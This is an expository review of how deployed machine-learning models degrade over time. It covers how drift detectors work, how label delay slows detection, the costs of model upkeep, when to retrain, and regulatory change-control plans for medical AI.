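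Another method adds up small deviations until they become too large to ignore. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in period t is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k),

where x_t is the latest measurement, μ is its normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Noori and colleagues applied this to a model that predicts circulatory failure in a Swiss intensive-care unit. They tracked the difference in AUROC between men and women over successive periods of 18 days. The sum reached 0.231, just above the warning level of 0.225, and then fell back, so they suspect that small numbers of patients caused the alarm. The warning level was itself uncertain, because they had only two periods from which to estimate normal variation. CUSUM can detect a lasting change sooner than a chart of separate points, but a slow decline and a small step can both trigger it.

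A log of changes outside the model would help more than a better statistical test. If a laboratory records the day it replaced a testing kit, researchers can compare the model's performance just before and just after that day, because a slow decline would have little effect over so short a period. To identify a seasonal drop in performance, they need at least two full years of data, so that they can compare each month with the same month a year earlier.

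A hazard curve shows how the failure rate changes with age, and estimating one requires many models. Researchers define failure, for example as an AUROC at least 0.05 below its starting value for three months in a row. For each age, they divide the number of models that fail by the number still working and under observation. Models that have not failed by the end of the study count for as long as researchers observed them. The hazard should be about the same at every age if random outside events cause most failures, but it should start near zero and rise if small losses accumulate until they cross the failure threshold.

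Mixing robust and fragile models can distort this curve. If half the models have a constant hazard of 10% a month and the other half 1%, the combined hazard starts at 5.5% but falls to 3.3% after a year and 1.9% after two. It falls because the fragile models tend to fail first, even though each model's own hazard stays the same. Researchers would therefore need separate curves for different kinds of task.

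### Which shapes the evidence favours

If degradation is normal, performance should fall with age, but the fall could be gradual, stepwise or sudden. If the world drifts continuously, most losses should be gradual, although Vela and colleagues also found explosive patterns. If degradation is limited and depends on the task, performance should stay level for long periods, with drops that follow identifiable events and sometimes reverse. The two kinds of software aging should produce different patterns of decline. A neglected product should lose value slowly, with steps when the systems around it change. With runtime aging, the risk of failure should rise with the time since the last restart, whether memory leaks grow smoothly or in steps.

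Hospital records fit the task-dependent view best over periods of a few years. The clearest drops follow a pandemic or a new record system, and the veterans' model was stable for three years before its precision fell. Over a decade, better medical care seems to gradually make risk estimates too high, but the evidence for a smooth change comes mostly from averages over many hospitals. The malware results are also inconclusive because a detector's average score covers many families of malware, so a smooth decline could consist of many small steps, each caused by a new family.

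Sudden failures are probably overrepresented in published cases. Nurses notice when alerts double in a month, but if a model loses a little accuracy each year, no one may ever notice. Many of the best-known examples also come from the spring of 2020, an exceptional time.

To find out which pattern of decline is most common, researchers could follow about 100 independent models on similar tasks for two years, recording each model's performance monthly and logging every known change in its surroundings. With a constant hazard of 5% a month, about 45 models would fail in the first year and 25 in the second. If the hazard doubled in the second year, about 38 would fail that year. The second-year figure would usually vary by chance by no more than seven or eight, so researchers could distinguish a constant hazard from one that doubled. The monthly records would show whether the models that failed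 had been declining beforehand or had worked normally until the month they failed.

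## Whether the decline can be seen in time

Tracking a model's performance each month requires knowing the true outcomes, which often arrive long after the predictions. People call degradation insidious because a model can lose much of its value before anyone notices. How likely this is depends mainly on the size of the loss and on whether the change shows up in data the operator already has.

### Why a failing model raises no error

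A classifier rarely stops with an error message, because its last step typically turns any set of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Even a meaningless input therefore produces a valid answer, and the program has no correct answer to compare it with.

The software around a model can also hide faults. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. If the software fails to match some users with their listening records, it fills in their activity as zero. The model then receives what looks like the normal record of an inactive user, and may predict that a loyal subscriber is about to cancel.

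Runtime aging is easier to spot than a decline in a model's accuracy, because an operator can read a server's memory use at any moment but not the model's accuracy.

### How long the evidence takes

Label delay is the time between making a prediction and learning the true outcome. In the streaming example it is 37 days, because the model scores each subscription seven days before it expires and a user counts as lost only after going 30 days past expiry without renewing. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait the "blind period". It lasts days or weeks for card fraud, which is often discovered when customers report it, and can last years for clinical predictions.

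The first outcomes to arrive can also mislead. A borrower can default on a three-year loan in the third month, but most borrowers who repay in full take the whole three years. A lender that looks only at settled loans will therefore overestimate the default rate at first.

Even without any delay, the operator needs enough outcomes to tell a real fall from chance. If a model's accuracy used to be p₀ and is now p₁, the number needed is about

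n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

The factor 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 90% to 88%, the numerator is 0.588 + 0.273 = 0.861. Dividing by 0.02 and squaring gives about 1,850 outcomes, or 37 weeks at 50 a week.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Outcomes needed | Weeks at 50 a week | Weeks if each outcome also takes 12 weeks to arrive |
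|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86 | 2 | 14 |
| 85% | 316 | 6 | 18 |
| 88% | 1,850 | 37 | 49 |
| 89% | 7,250 | 145 | 157 |

Label delay matters most for large falls in accuracy, which would otherwise be obvious within weeks. Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions a week and the operator learns the outcomes of only 50. A ten-point fall would cause about 14,000 extra errors before detection, and a two-point fall about 10,000. The smaller fall would cause nearly as many errors because it would go undetected for longer.

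These figures assume the operator knows the old accuracy exactly. An operator who has to estimate it from a sample would need about 3,840 outcomes from each period to detect the two-point fall.

### Detectors that follow the errors

The formula applies to a single test at a planned time. Operators who check continuously need a different method, because repeating a 5% test every week would soon produce a false alarm. One of the oldest such methods is the Drift Detection Method (DDM). After each outcome, it updates the model's overall error rate p and the standard error of that rate, s = √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of outcomes so far. It stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest. It issues a warning when p + s reaches the stored p plus two stored standard errors, and declares drift at three.

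Suppose a model has made errors in 10% of 1,000 cases, so s is 0.95 percentage points, the warning level is 11.9% and the drift level is 12.8%. Because p averages the old cases with the new ones, it rises slowly when the error rate increases. If the error rate on new cases jumps to 20%, p + s reaches the drift level after about 240 more outcomes. If it rises only to 12%, p + s reaches the warning level after about 1,900 more outcomes but peaks at about 12.1%, so DDM will probably never declare drift.

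Adaptive Windowing (ADWIN) avoids this dilution. It keeps a window of recent results, splits it at many points and compares the error rates on the two sides. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older part.

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, compared such detectors on artificial data streams of 20,000 cases. Some streams changed halfway through and others stayed the same, with ten runs of each kind. These are the results at the detectors' default settings:

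| Detector | False alarms | Missed changes | Delay, in cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% on the stream with the subtler concept drift | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| Page-Hinkley, a cumulative-sum test | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| Classifier that compares only inputs | 0% | All concept drift | 1,000 |

No setting that Oda tried, however strict, stopped DDM from raising false alarms on unchanging data. Stricter settings could prevent Page-Hinkley's false alarms, but it then missed every case of the subtler drift. Oda's own detector, which uses both inputs and outcomes, had no false alarms or misses. However, Oda also designed the test, and 40 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9%. When outcomes arrived 1,000 or 2,000 cases late, this detector found concept drift exactly that much later.

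False alarms do harm if a system responds to them automatically. In *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, Vaquet and Hinder (2026) tested 36 combinations of data, model and detector in which every alarm reset the model. In 26 of them, runs with more false alarms had significantly higher prediction error.

Error-based detectors can also help with runtime aging when engineers use a trained model to recognise it, because that model can itself become less accurate when the workload changes. In *Adaptive Detection of Software Aging under Workload Shift*, Moura, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest to recognise aging from the memory use of a database server under a light load. Its F1 score was almost 1.00 under that load, but 0.77 under a medium load and 0.82 under a heavy one.

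Moura and colleagues then simulated sudden, gradual and alternating changes in load, and retrained the model on the latest 2,000 measurements (just under three hours of data) after each alarm. With the ADWIN detector, F1 stayed above 0.93 in every scenario. With the DDM detector, F1 rose from 0.85 to 0.93 for the gradual change but fell from 0.81 to 0.70 for the sudden change from light to medium load. They suspect that DDM triggered retraining while the data still mixed the two loads. Both detectors received the correct answer right after each prediction, but those answers came from a trend analysis of the complete 48-hour record, which nobody would have while the server was still running.

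### Detectors that compare inputs

Operators who cannot wait for outcomes often compare new inputs with old ones. A common measure in banking is the population stability index (PSI). The operator sorts the old values of an input into, say, ten equally full bins, and calculates

PSI = the sum over all bins of (q − p) × ln(q/p),

where p is a bin's share of the old cases and q its share of the new ones. By convention, a value above 0.2 is an alarm. But with ten bins, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/n in a batch of n cases, which is 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.045 for 200.

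Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring 14 inputs that did not change. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, had fewer than one false alarm in 30 days and detected the larger shifts in people's ages on up to 90% of days. Its false-alarm count is suspiciously low, because even a single test at the 5% level should average 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. The count was the same with and without a correction for multiple tests, although Singh writes that the correction reduced it substantially.

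A detector can correctly flag a change in inputs even when the model's performance has not declined. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024), a detector that combined image features with model outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays from an Ontario hospital group after a delay, but the classifier's average AUROC over 14 conditions barely changed. Detection also required many images. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of male patients, samples of 500 images were never enough to detect the shift, and samples of 4,000 were enough only once the increase reached 40%. Small clinics can take months to collect 4,000 images.

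Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, separated change from harm more directly. They altered the internal features of two chest X-ray networks in directions that don't affect the final layer's output, so the predictions stayed the same apart from rounding. A detector that compared internal features raised an alarm in all six tests, while one that compared outputs raised none. When they instead distorted the images in 30 ways, such as blurring, the alarm rate was 97% for the feature detector and 52% for the output detector.

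Changes in the average predicted probability best predicted worse probability estimates, while changes in the internal features best predicted a loss in AUROC. Both networks fell short of the study's own minimum standard for ranking patients. Two other networks that met a standard set for them gave the same result in the test with unchanged predictions.

A shift in inputs does no harm if the model ignores what has changed or handles the new cases equally well. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) found shifted inputs in later periods of a fraud dataset but no significant fall in a random forest's performance. Vaquet and Hinder cite an earlier study in which drift raised errors only slightly on real datasets.

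The opposite failure, not detecting drift that has occurred, is more serious. Solozobov added artificial drift to a dataset of about 590,000 card transactions. Monitoring the inputs and the model's scores detected the drift every time the inputs changed, but never when only the relation between inputs and fraud changed.

### A change in hospital codes

Input shifts and performance losses sometimes coincide. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) asked whether input shifts can serve as a warning of performance losses. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, with 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019. They trained models on each year's data to predict death in hospital and tested them on each of the other years. Separately, they grouped the years by how similar their data were.

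Both methods divided the years into an earlier and a later group, with the break around the hospital's switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes. Models did best when they were trained and tested on years from the same group. The match between the groupings was statistically significant for nearly every performance measure.

This is good evidence that the new codes affected both the data and the models, but weak evidence of an early warning. The researchers grouped the years after seeing all 12. For the one measure they show in detail, the break in performance came in 2014 and the break in the data in 2015. Either could be a year off because the dates in the database are disguised. The significance test also treats the years as independent, although neighbouring years tend to be alike. Hospitals knew in advance when the new codes would arrive, so they could have expected a problem before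 the statistics showed one.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Other methods try to estimate the model's current accuracy instead of only detecting change. The simplest uses the model's average confidence as the estimate, so an average confidence of 84% gives an estimated accuracy of 84%. Because neural networks are often overconfident, the operator first adjusts the confidence scores to match the model's accuracy on old cases with known outcomes.

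*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) presents average thresholded confidence, which instead counts the cases that fall below a confidence threshold. If the model was wrong on 10% of old cases, the operator sets the threshold so that 10% of the old cases fall below it. If 16% of new cases fall below the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 84%. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes alternatives based on how often several models agree, or on how far the new data are from the old.

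Applying the same adjustment to every class can work badly when some classes are rare, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) therefore adjust each class separately and combine several confidence measures. Across 6,572 test settings, their tool reduced the error of the estimates by 43% for real-world classification tasks and by more than half for outlining structures in images. They designed it mainly for changes in how images are taken, such as a new scanner.

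All these estimates assume that the relation between confidence and accuracy has not changed. Solozobov points out that concept drift changes it, usually making the estimate too optimistic. Label shift can change it too. In the earlier example of a hospital where the disease rate halved, a confidence-based method would still estimate that 47% of alarms were correct, when the true share had fallen to 30%. Hospital models often lose calibration before they lose ranking ability, so confidence is least reliable for one of the most common kinds of decline in that field.

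Some methods make weaker assumptions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the outcome rate and a few inputs to change together, as long as the other inputs still depend on the outcome and those few inputs in the same way.

### Testing a model under simulated production shifts

An estimate can also be wrong if the operator misjudges what caused a shift. In the streaming example, Leest and colleagues compared a real fall in listening with a software fault that set half the users' activity to zero. The data can look similar, but only the real fall makes users more likely to leave.

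They tested two standard methods. Importance weighting, the reweighting of old cases described earlier, assumes that the users have changed. Optimal transport pairs new records with old ones and copies the old outcomes, which assumes that only the recording has changed. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score:

| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
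|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Software lost activity data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption held but was worse than doing nothing when the assumption failed. When both changes occurred together, both methods did worse than assuming F1 had stayed the same.

Leest and colleagues propose recreating current conditions in old cases whose outcomes are known. The operator first reproduces each known software fault in those cases, for example by deleting the same share of ages and filling the gaps as the live system does. The operator then weights the cases so that the unaffected inputs match the current mix of users, runs the model on the altered cases, and scores its predictions against the known outcomes.

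With artificial missing data added to the real streaming records, this method reduced the average error in estimated F1 from 0.112 (assuming no change) to 0.068, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting. Across 12 other datasets, the error fell from 0.048 to 0.026. For loan defaults with missing data, however, assuming no change in F1 was slightly more accurate. The main tests assumed that the operator had correctly identified every fault, and the estimates got worse as more faults went unidentified.

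In a 12-week simulation of the streaming service, the method beat importance weighting on average but missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8. The drop occurred even without the artificial faults, when the share of users who left nearly doubled in a week. Because labels were delayed by 37 days, the outcomes that could have revealed the drop would have arrived in about week 13.

### What no amount of input data can reveal

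No detector that uses only a system's inputs can tell whether the correct answers have changed if the inputs would be the same either way. It receives the same data in both cases, so it must raise an alarm equally often. If it raises an alarm 80% of the time when the answers have changed, it will also raise a false alarm 80% of the time when they have not.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a version of this limit for systems that return a list of possible answers. Collecting more inputs gives a better estimate of their distribution but cannot show which outcomes go with them. Guarantees are possible under pure covariate shift or pure label shift, because each assumption rules out one of the two futures. The operator has to justify the assumption from knowledge of the field or check it against outcomes.

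### Which declines are insidious

Large covariate shift is usually easy to detect if someone compares new inputs with earlier ones, but finding out whether it does harm takes longer. Software faults also often leave traces, such as the growing share of missing inputs in the four live hospital systems described earlier.

Pure label shift can also be detected, because it changes how often the model flags a case. In the hospital example, the model flagged 17% of patients when 10% had the disease and 13.5% when 5% did. Since it flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, the new disease rate must be (13.5 − 10)/(80 − 10) = 5%. The operator can calculate this without any diagnoses, as long as the disease itself looks the same.

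Concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged is "insidious" only until enough outcomes arrive to reveal it. Heart surgery registries usually record within weeks whether a patient died in hospital, so anyone who compared predictions with deaths could see that EuroSCORE increasingly overestimated risk. A lender may wait months for outcomes, and a small loss of accuracy could then go undetected for another year. In fraud detection, drift can be even harder to see, because criminals have a reason to keep their transactions looking normal while they change their methods.

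## What upkeep costs and whether retraining restores a model

Repairing a model that has declined means collecting recent cases, retraining or adjusting the model, and testing the result. Even a model that hasn't declined needs upkeep, because the software around it has to keep supplying the same inputs in the same form.

### Why small changes spread

The best-known account of these costs is *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015). They argued that teams can build and deploy a model quickly but often face "massive ongoing maintenance costs" afterwards. They used the idea of technical debt, which Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 to describe shortcuts that save time now and create work later. In their view, machine-learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code, plus others that come from depending on data.

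One such problem is entanglement, which they sum up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model weighs its inputs against one another, so a change in one input alters the best weights for the others. Suppose a model estimates a room's temperature from two equally noisy thermometers and gives each a weight of 0.5. If someone replaces the first with one whose errors have a quarter of the variance, the best weights become 0.8 and 0.2. The retrained model relies much less on the second thermometer, even though that thermometer has not changed.

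Another problem is unstable data dependencies. A model's inputs often come from systems that other teams run and may change without notice. Sculley and colleagues warn that even correcting a mistake in an input can do harm, because the model has learned to compensate for it. Suppose a delivery takes 10 minutes plus 3 minutes per kilometre, but a mapping service reports every distance 20% too short. A model trained on those distances will learn to add 3.75 minutes per reported kilometre, and its predictions will be right. If the mapping team then fixes the error, the model will still add 3.75 minutes per kilometre, so its predictions will be too long by 0.75 minutes per kilometre.

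| True distance | Actual time | Prediction before the fix | Prediction after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km | 22 minutes | 22 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 8 km | 34 minutes | 34 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 12 km | 46 minutes | 46 minutes | 55 minutes |

Every prediction is now too high, although the roads, drivers and model have not changed. The model's owners could have avoided this by keeping a copy of the old mapping data until they had tested the new version. But then someone has to maintain two versions, and the old one gradually goes out of date.

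Undeclared users of a model can also cause trouble downstream. If another team has started to set delivery fees from the model's predictions without telling the model's owners, retraining the model will change the fees. The owners may not find out until customers complain.

Much of the remaining work is glue code, which moves data into and out of a general-purpose machine-learning package. Sculley and colleagues suggest that a mature system might consist of at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue code. They offer these figures as an illustration from experience and don't measure costs. They also acknowledge that technical debt has no strict metric.

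### What later studies have counted

Researchers have since tried to measure technical debt by counting comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut, such as "TODO: fix this properly". Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, used an automatic classifier to find such comments in 477 open-source projects, 159 of each type:

| | Language-model projects | Other machine-learning projects | Ordinary software |
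|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that admit debt | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Median time to a project's first admitted debt | 492 days | 204 days | 1,005 days |
| Median time a debt lasted | 553 days | 401 days | 776 days |
| Debts eventually removed | 49% | 54% | 56% |

Programmers admitted 1.27 times as much technical debt in machine-learning projects as in ordinary ones, compared with about twice as much in an earlier study of similar projects. Debt appeared sooner in the machine-learning projects but was also cleared sooner. In each of the three groups, programmers removed less than 5% of the first debts they had admitted in a file.

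The difference in the first row is small enough to be an artefact. The researchers checked 377 of the language-model comments by hand and found that 44% were not admissions of debt. If the classifier had been wrong about 32% of the comments from ordinary software, both true shares would be 2.2%. The groups also differ in age, because the language-model projects all began after November 2022.

Other studies support the claim that the burden lies mostly around the model. *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Ximenes, Alves and colleagues, 2025), a focus-group study, identified 24 coding issues as highly relevant to technical debt, 14 of them in data preparation. Selvanayagam and colleagues found the largest share of language-model debt, 30%, in deployment and monitoring. *A First Look at the Lifecycle of DL-Specific Self-Admitted Technical Debt*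 (Recupito, De Martino and colleagues, 2025) reports that debts about hardware and training lasted longest in 40 deep-learning projects. But the study covered only debts still in the code, so its figures show the age of unresolved debts rather than how long programmers usually take to fix one.

These studies come closest to a like-for-like comparison with ordinary software when they compare comments in similar projects. But comments are a poor measure of how much work upkeep takes, since one may stand for an hour's work and another for a month's. A proper comparison would record the hours spent on pairs of systems that do the same job, one learned and one written by hand, but published examples are hard to find.

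### Where the 90% figure comes from

People often say that maintenance accounts for 90% of the cost of ordinary software. Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) still cite a version of this figure in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* Koskinen's *Software Maintenance Costs* (2015) lists eight such estimates with their sources. The two above 90% come from 1990 and 2000 articles in the magazines Datamation and IT Pro, respectively. Others range from just over 50% to 75%, but they measure different things, including total software costs, a department's annual budget and staff time.

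Maintenance can take up a larger share of the total work on a program simply because the program has lasted longer, so a high share can be a sign of success. Suppose ten programmers spend a year building a program and two then maintain it. After 15 years of maintenance, that upkeep accounts for 30 of the 40 person-years, or 75%. After 45 years, it accounts for 90 of 100, or 90%.

The lowest estimate has the clearest origin. Bennet Lientz and Burton Swanson surveyed 487 data-processing organisations from late 1977 and found that staff spent about half their time on maintenance. Later writers have quoted the details in several conflicting versions, so the programmer Jim Bird went back to their 1980 book. As he explains in DZone's *Lientz and Swanson on Software Maintenance*, some writers had confused the survey with a pilot study of 69 organisations. The main survey divided maintenance like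 this:

| Kind of work | Share of maintenance |
|---|---|
| Enhancements for customers | 41.8% |
| Emergency fixes and routine debugging | 21.7% |
| Adapting to changed data inputs and files | 17.4% |
| Better documentation and faster code | 9.5% |
| Adapting to changed hardware and system software | 6.2% |
| Other | 3.4% |

The largest maintenance item is really new development. Adapting a program to its surroundings, the work most like retraining a model, made up 23.6% of maintenance and therefore about 12% of staff time. That 12% is a much better comparison than 90% for the cost of keeping a model current, but it describes business computing in the 1970s.

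It also depends on what the organisations counted as maintenance. GAO's *Federal Agencies' Maintenance of Computer Programs* (1981), an audit of 15 US government computer sites, found no uniform definition of the term. Records of actual changes can also differ from survey results. In the Linux kernel, the GCC compiler and one commercial product, the share of changes that fixed faults was more than twice the 17.4% in the pilot study.

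The survey is decent evidence that maintenance took up about half of staff time at the time. The figures above 90% are too poorly documented to support a comparison with machine learning.

### Three kinds of repair

A model's owner can recalibrate it, fine-tune it or retrain it from the beginning.

| Repair | What it changes | What it can fix | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | The conversion of scores into probabilities | Risks that are too high, too low or too extreme | Relatively few recent outcomes |
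| Fine-tuning | The existing weights, starting from their current values | Some errors in ranking as well | More recent cases, and usually some old ones |
| Full retraining | All the weights, from a new start | Any shift that the new data reveal | Enough data for a whole model, and thorough testing |

The simplest recalibration uses the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

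The number a moves all the risks up or down, and b spreads them out or draws them together. If better care has halved every patient's odds of dying, the right correction is a = −0.69 (the natural logarithm of one-half) and b = 1, which turns a predicted risk of 10% into 5.3% and one of 40% into 25%. Recalibration keeps the patients in the same order as long as b is positive, so it cannot correct the ranking if one patient's risk has fallen below that of someone the model ranks lower.

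Fine-tuning and full retraining can correct the order, because they change how the model uses its inputs. If a software fault deletes an input, it is usually better to restore the input than to fine-tune or retrain the model. No repair will bring back the old score if the cases have become harder for every model.

A newly trained model can also be out of date on its first day. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, point out that if an event becomes steadily more common over five years of training data, the model's predicted risks will match the middle of that period, so the model in effect starts two and a half years behind. One solution is to train on all five years, which gives the model plenty of cases to learn from, and then recalibrate on the most recent data.

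### Choosing when to retrain

Few owners of medical models weigh costs when deciding when to update them. According to Jenkins and colleagues, revisions usually happen at arbitrary times and depend on funding. The developers of QRISK, the British heart-disease score, update it every year, but EuroSCORE II arrived about 13 years after the original EuroSCORE.

If a model declines steadily, its owner can calculate the best interval. Suppose retraining costs 20,000 and fully restores the model. A new model causes no losses, but they then grow by 1,000 a month each month, reaching a rate of 1,000 a month after one month and 2,000 a month after two. With T months between retrainings, the losses in each cycle add up to 500T², so

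average cost per month = 20,000/T + 500T.

As T rises, the first term falls and the second grows. Their sum is lowest when the two terms are equal, at T = √(2 × 20,000/1,000) = √40, or about 6.3 months.

| Months between retrainings | 3 | 4 | 6.3 | 10 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, per month | 6,667 | 5,000 | 3,162 | 2,000 | 1,667 | 833 |
| Losses, per month | 1,500 | 2,000 | 3,162 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
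| Total, per month | 8,167 | 7,000 | 6,325 | 7,000 | 7,667 | 12,833 |

The owner doesn't need to be precise. Any interval between four and ten months costs at most 11% more than the best one.

Label delay adds the same cost however often a model is retrained. If the latest outcomes are always three months old, each new model starts three months out of date, which adds 3,000 a month.

A fixed schedule works less well for sudden breaks. Suppose instead that a model works perfectly until it breaks, with a constant hazard of 5% a month, and then costs its owner 10,000 a month until someone retrains it. The owner can retrain on fixed dates or pay 1,000 a month for monitoring and retrain only after a break.

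| Policy | Average cost per month |
|---|---|
| Retrain every 6 months | 4,694 |
| Retrain every 11 months, the best schedule | 4,126 |
| Monitor, and retrain 1 month after a break | 2,429 |
| Monitor, and retrain 6 months after a break | 4,077 |

With the best schedule, 58% of retrainings replace a model that still works. A trigger avoids this waste, but its advantage almost disappears if the owner takes six months to notice the break. False alarms, at 20,000 each, would reduce that advantage further.

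When a model declines steadily, monitoring adds little, because even a perfect trigger would go off after 6.3 months, when the owner was already due to retrain. Many real models probably face both steady decline and sudden breaks, so it makes sense to retrain on a schedule and also monitor for breaks in between.

### Whether the new model is better

These calculations assume that retraining works. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, using models that predict acute kidney injury at a Kansas hospital. They trained one model on patients from 2010 and 2011 and compared it with new models trained on each year from 2012 to 2017.

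New models trained on a full year's data usually did better than the old one. Their gain in AUROC tended to grow over time but never exceeded 0.051. When the new models were trained on only a quarter of that data, the old model was better at predicting any kidney injury until 2014, and the new ones were better from 2015. For the most severe injuries, the old model was also better until 2014, and after that the two were close. The new models probably had too few cases to replace what the old model had learned from two full years. A quarter of the 2012 training data contained only about 34 patients with a severe injury.

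Combining an old model updated with new data and a newly trained model gave the best results throughout. With a quarter of the data, the combination's average AUROC for any kidney injury was 0.03 higher than the new model's and 0.02 higher than the old one's. Some of this advantage may come from having more data, because Zhang and colleagues did not test a single model trained on the old and new patients together. They also tested each new model on patients from the year it was trained on. A hospital would have to use the model on later patients, so it would probably gain less.

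Retraining does not always restore performance. Training on later years did not help the *Wild-Time* models that predicted hospital readmission. One of the malware detectors described earlier kept getting worse even though it learned from 400 newly labelled apps every month.

A new model can also score higher overall and still fail on cases that the old one got right. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases:

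| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 |

Accuracy has risen from 90% to 92%, but the new model makes 30 errors that the old one didn't. These errors can do disproportionate harm if staff have learned when to trust the old model. To find them, the owner has to run both models on the same cases, because the accuracy figures don't show which cases each model got wrong.

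Fine-tuning in particular can cause forgetting. If a team fine-tunes a model on only winter records, the changes that improve its winter predictions can worsen its summer ones, because the same weights produce both. The team may not notice until summer. Mixing old cases into the new training data reduces this risk.

Fresh labels can be wrong, too. Suppose 2% of card payments are fraudulent, but customers have reported only half of last month's fraud. A model retrained on that month will learn from data with a fraud rate of 1%, in which the unreported frauds are labeled as honest payments. Waiting for more reports would improve the labels but make the data older. And if people have acted on the old model's predictions, their actions will have altered the outcomes used to train the new one.

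### Weighing stability against cost

Frequent updates can also make a model's behaviour less predictable. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared four policies for a model that predicts loan defaults. Using 1.35 million loans, they trained the first model on those issued before 2010 and tested each policy on every year from 2010 to 2018.

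They measured instability by volatility, which is the average yearly change in AUROC plus the average yearly change in calibration error, with increases and decreases both counted as positive. They assumed that a recalibration costs 1 unit and a retraining costs 5. The fourth policy updates the model only when the inputs have shifted enough. It recalibrates the model after a moderate shift if calibration is poor, and retrains it after a large shift.

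| Policy | Average AUROC | Average calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The triggered policy achieved 62% of yearly retraining's AUROC gain at 27% of its cost. Yearly recalibration improved calibration on average but made it more variable. Rahman and Tabassum suspect their flexible recalibration method overreacted to chance variation in a single year's loans.

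The result is promising for triggers, but several choices favour them. Rahman and Tabassum set the trigger's thresholds using the same nine years on which they tested it, so a lender starting in 2010 could not have known which thresholds to use. The lender would also have had to wait a long time for labels. Part of the gain from retraining may come from having more data, since the original model learned from only two and a half years of lending.

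The evidence on stability is weaker still. The four policies' confidence intervals for volatility overlap widely. For the model that was never updated, the interval of 0.033 to 0.078 doesn't contain the measured value of 0.032, probably because the method for calculating the intervals shuffles the order of the years. Low volatility is a questionable goal in any case, because the measure penalises a sudden improvement as much as a sudden decline and would give a perfect score to a model that is equally bad every year.

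### Rules on monitoring and updates

Medical regulators have had to decide when an updated model counts as a new product. If every retraining needed new approval, manufacturers would have a reason to leave old models in place. For example, if an application added 60,000 to the earlier cost of 20,000, the best interval between retrainings would double from 6.3 months to 12.6.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this through predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer describes in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA issued its final guidance on such plans for AI software in August 2025, according to *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a 2026 article from the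 insurer Medmarc. An international forum of device regulators has since published its own guidance, which covers all medical software, with or without AI. In it, the forum assumes that the device's intended use will stay the same.

These plans make repairs easier, but they don't ensure that anyone notices a decline. The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices after approval has been in draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In August 2026, the agency also requested comments on how to monitor devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

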